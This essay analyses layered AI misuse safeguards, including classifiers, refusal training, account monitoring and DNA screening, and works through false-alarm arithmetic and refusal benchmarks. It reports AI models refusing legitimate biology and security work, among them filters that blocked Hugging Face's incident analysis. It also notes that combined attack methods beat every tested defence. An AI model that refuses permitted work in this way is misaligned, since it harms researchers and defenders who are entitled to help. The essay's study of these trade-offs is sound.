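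Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as using "independent and overlapping" layers, but two safeguards that judge the same text are unlikely to be fully independent. If a request contains no sign of harm, both a classifier and the model may let it through. A bank or a DNA supplier has other information, such as who the customer is, so it should be less likely to make the same mistakes.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested training-data filtering combined with circuit breaking. Filtering resists retraining but not papers supplied by a user, and circuit breaking has the opposite strengths. Models with both safeguards also resisted two other kinds of attack better than models with only one, and did about as well on the remaining tests. But no defence they tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attack that combined several methods.

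The two safeguards covered each other's weaknesses against one kind of attack at a time. An estimate based only on those tests would have been too optimistic about an attacker who combined methods. The 1 per cent in the example is probably too optimistic as well if the company measured each layer separately and multiplied the results.

### False alarms add up

Usually any one layer can block a request, so attacks and harmless requests alike must pass every layer. The layers' miss rates are therefore multiplied together, making missed attacks rarer, while their false alarm rates roughly add, so more harmless requests are blocked.

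Suppose the service receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, and each of the three layers wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones. Anthropic's latest classifiers refused real requests at about that rate. On its own, the classifier flags about 500 harmless requests and catches nine of the ten harmful ones. The table shows the effect of adding the other two layers, assuming that each layer's misses and false alarms are independent of those of the other layers.

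| Layers in use | Harmful requests caught, out of 10 | Harmless requests flagged | Extra false alarms per extra harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 9 | 500 | 56 |
| Classifier and refusal training | 9.8 | 1,000 | 625 |
| Classifier, refusal training and account monitoring | 9.9 | 1,500 | 5,000 |

The third layer blocks 5,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. That may be worthwhile if the harmful request could help somebody start a pandemic, but not if it's for a fraudulent letter. And if every harmful request that gets past the classifier also gets past the other layers, the company still catches only nine harmful requests but has up to three times as many false alarms.

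A company can avoid some wrongful blocks by blocking a request only when it triggers two layers. Requiring both the classifier and the refusal training to be triggered would catch about seven of the ten harmful requests and, if their false alarms were independent, wrongly block one harmless request in four million. Real safeguards tend to be triggered by the same words, so the reduction in wrongful blocks would be smaller. Anthropic's two-step classifier works on a similar principle.

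### What to do with a flagged request

In the example, only nine of the 509 requests that the classifier flags are harmful, or fewer than 2 per cent. There are so many harmless requests that even a classifier with a tiny error rate flags far more of them than real attacks.

Catching more of the harmful requests barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all ten, 10 of its 510 flags would be correct, still about 2 per cent. If the company instead halved the false alarms, 9 of 259 flags would be correct, or 3.5 per cent.

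Blocking the requests automatically may still be reasonable, because most people lose only a few minutes. But particular groups can bear a much greater burden than average. Suppose virologists send 2,000 of the million requests and receive all 500 false alarms. The company then blocks a quarter of their requests, and they can't get their work done, even though it can truthfully report that it blocks only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

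Human review reduces these mistakes, but at five minutes each, the 509 flagged requests would take about 42 hours to review. A service with a billion requests a day would need about 5,300 reviewers working eight-hour days. Companies therefore need a way to choose which flags people should review, such as prioritizing accounts with many flags.

Reporting every flagged request to the police would be much worse. If each request came from a different person, the company would report more than 50 innocent people for every attacker. If a reviewer first cleared 99 per cent of the harmless requests and recognised eight of the nine harmful ones, the company would report 13 people, five of them innocent.

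Real reviewers may find it hard to do even that well. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially worrying research efforts in 30 days of activity. Some users had hidden the purpose of their research, but Anthropic couldn't be certain whether they intended harm.

The more a mistake would harm the user, the more evidence a company should need before acting. A weak suspicion can justify pausing an answer while a second program checks it. Closing an account takes away a tool that someone may need for work, so it should require more evidence. A report to the police could end an innocent scientist's career, so it should generally follow a human review and rest on evidence beyond the subject of a question, such as a stated plan to hurt people.

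### Scientists whom the models refused

Biologists complained throughout 2026 that AI models refused ordinary work. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the biology software company LatchBio, tested this on 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each combination was given 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that concealed a biological hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the legitimate tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones.

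Nearly every combination refused legitimate work more often than hazardous work. But the test was unusually hard, because the legitimate tasks were full of terms that might trigger a filter and experts had written the hazardous ones to look like ordinary research. Most real requests are easier to judge, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often an average biologist gets a refusal.

The test also shows how one layer can interfere with another. The provider's filter blocked 40 per cent of the legitimate tasks before they reached GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4 per cent.

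LatchBio then asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok identified between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the hazards this way, up from 13 per cent. But in one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20 per cent of the legitimate tasks, so more reasoning may have made it more likely to reject any task. The filter had blocked so many tasks that few of the model's own decisions were left to study.

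Developers differ greatly in how strict they are. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test with 144 harmless biology questions, some of them close to risky topics, and another set that models should refuse to answer for the general public. Results on the second set differed by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models from 10 major developers, so a developer whose models refuse too little can't easily blame the state of the technology.

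One model's refusal may achieve little if other models answer the same question. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a way to remove human cells from patients' samples, which helps laboratories identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four leading open models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best open-model answers, one of which cost five cents, at 85 per cent and Opus 5's answer at 75 per cent.

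This was one question with one judge, so it isn't a fair ranking of the models. But anyone willing to try another service could still get the information that was refused. bede.im also found Claude's filters erratic. In one week, Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

Some of the people affected work on urgent public health problems. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is by a researcher in Nigeria who set out to design a vaccine against Lassa fever after the government asked scientists for one. The researcher used three AI systems for guidance and asks whether such models could learn to recognise a good purpose.

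### Defenders in the middle of an attack

A filter's false alarm can hinder a security team while it is responding to an attack. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions with leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

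People drew different lessons from the incident. Hugging Face wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before they need it. Its chief executive was blunter in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), calling closed models dangerous to rely on during an attack because defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. *When guardrails go wrong*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, treats the incident as evidence against the idea that closed models with strong safeguards will protect everyone else.

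That last conclusion goes too far. The incident shows that a defender once needed an open model, but it doesn't show how many attackers the same filters had stopped, and nobody would have noticed those cases in the same way. It does show that false alarms can cause some of the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Hugging Face also had the computers and staff to run a large open model itself, which many hospitals and small firms lack.

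Stricter filters may make this worse. After the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, the security researcher Katie Moussouris said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a more careful way to decide. Many current policies ban whole topics or rely on what users say they intend. The framework instead considers the technical content of a request and rates it on five points:

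- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm the attack could do
- how technically complex the request is
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it

The last point brings the base rate into the decision. If thousands of defenders send a certain kind of request for every attacker who does, blocking it will mostly hurt defenders. Under the framework, the company must decide openly whether answering both groups is better than refusing both.

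### Who pays for each stage

Often one group of people pays for a safeguard, another is protected by it, and a third loses something because of its errors.

| Safeguard | Who pays to run it | Who loses when it blocks something legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The developer | Everyone who needs the missing knowledge |
| Refusal training | The developer | Users whose requests resemble harmful ones |
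| Classifiers and account monitoring | The company that runs the service | The same users, who may also lose their accounts |
| Checks on DNA orders | Suppliers, then their customers and research funders | Scientists who wait for an order |
| Checks by platforms and payment firms | The platform or payment firm | People with lawful posts, adverts or businesses |

The direct costs of safeguards on the model can be small. O'Brien's team needed about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips to filter its training data, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 an hour per chip. Anthropic's latest classifiers add about 1 per cent to the cost of running a model. Most of the burden falls on users, so a company that considers only these bills may think another layer is nearly free.

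When safeguards are too weak, the public suffers the resulting fraud or disease, and when they are too strict, a vaccine may arrive later without anyone knowing which refusal delayed it. These harms hardly appear in any company's accounts. A developer has some reason to care about both, since weak safeguards can lose it its reputation and strict ones can lose it customers, but it doesn't bear the full harm of either. Bengio and colleagues therefore tell policymakers to consider the incentives of everyone involved and who is best placed to reduce a risk.

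Safeguards also become less useful when customers leave. If a biologist moves to an open model after too many refusals, the closed service loses her fees and monitors a smaller share of the biology people do with AI.

Trusted access helps only the scientists whom a company has vetted. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complains that university researchers in Brazil and elsewhere outside the major research centres get blanket refusals. A forum post can't show how common this is, but such refusals are a predictable result of vetting people by their employer. Developers could check for them by publishing refusal and approval rates by country and type of institution.

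### Duplication and complacency

Several layers of safeguards on one company's service can be redundant in a way that no test of that service would reveal, because attackers can use a different model. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) points out that anyone can download Kimi K3 and use it for hacking. On this view, adding another safeguard to a closed model is mostly wasted effort.

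The three-layer example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose 30 per cent of attackers use a downloaded model with no working safeguards, and the rest face the three layers. Then 30.7 per cent of attacks get through, almost all of them from the downloaded model. A fourth layer on the closed service that halved the remaining misses would reduce the total only to about 30.4 per cent. A check outside the model that stopped half of all attacks, whichever model the attackers used, would reduce it to about 15.4 per cent.

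But the same example shows why the company should keep its existing layers. Without them, every attack would get past the model, and the outside check would stop only half of them. The objection is a good reason to put the next safeguard somewhere else.

Complacency is harder to measure. People who maintain one layer may take less care because they expect another layer to catch their mistakes. If each of the three layers in the example missed twice as many attacks, the miss rates would be 20, 40 and 100 per cent, and together the layers would let 8 per cent through. That is eight times as many as before, and nearly as many as the classifier alone would let through when its staff were careful.

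Something like this may have happened with the DNA suppliers that had screening software but still shipped suspicious orders in the 2024 test. O'Brien has a similar worry about training-data filtering. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that outsiders had done little to check whether companies followed their own safety plans, so a neglected layer could go unnoticed for a long time.

Supporters of layering can reply that this is a reason to test the layers, since a single safeguard would leave nothing to catch its failures. A company could test each layer with the others switched off, which would make it hard for one team to rely on another's work to cover weaknesses in its own. It would then test all the layers together against people who can combine attack methods, and record which attacks only one layer caught and which harmless requests only that layer blocked. If account monitoring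 caught nothing that the classifier had missed but blocked hundreds of harmless requests per million that the classifier had allowed, the company should switch it off or redesign it.
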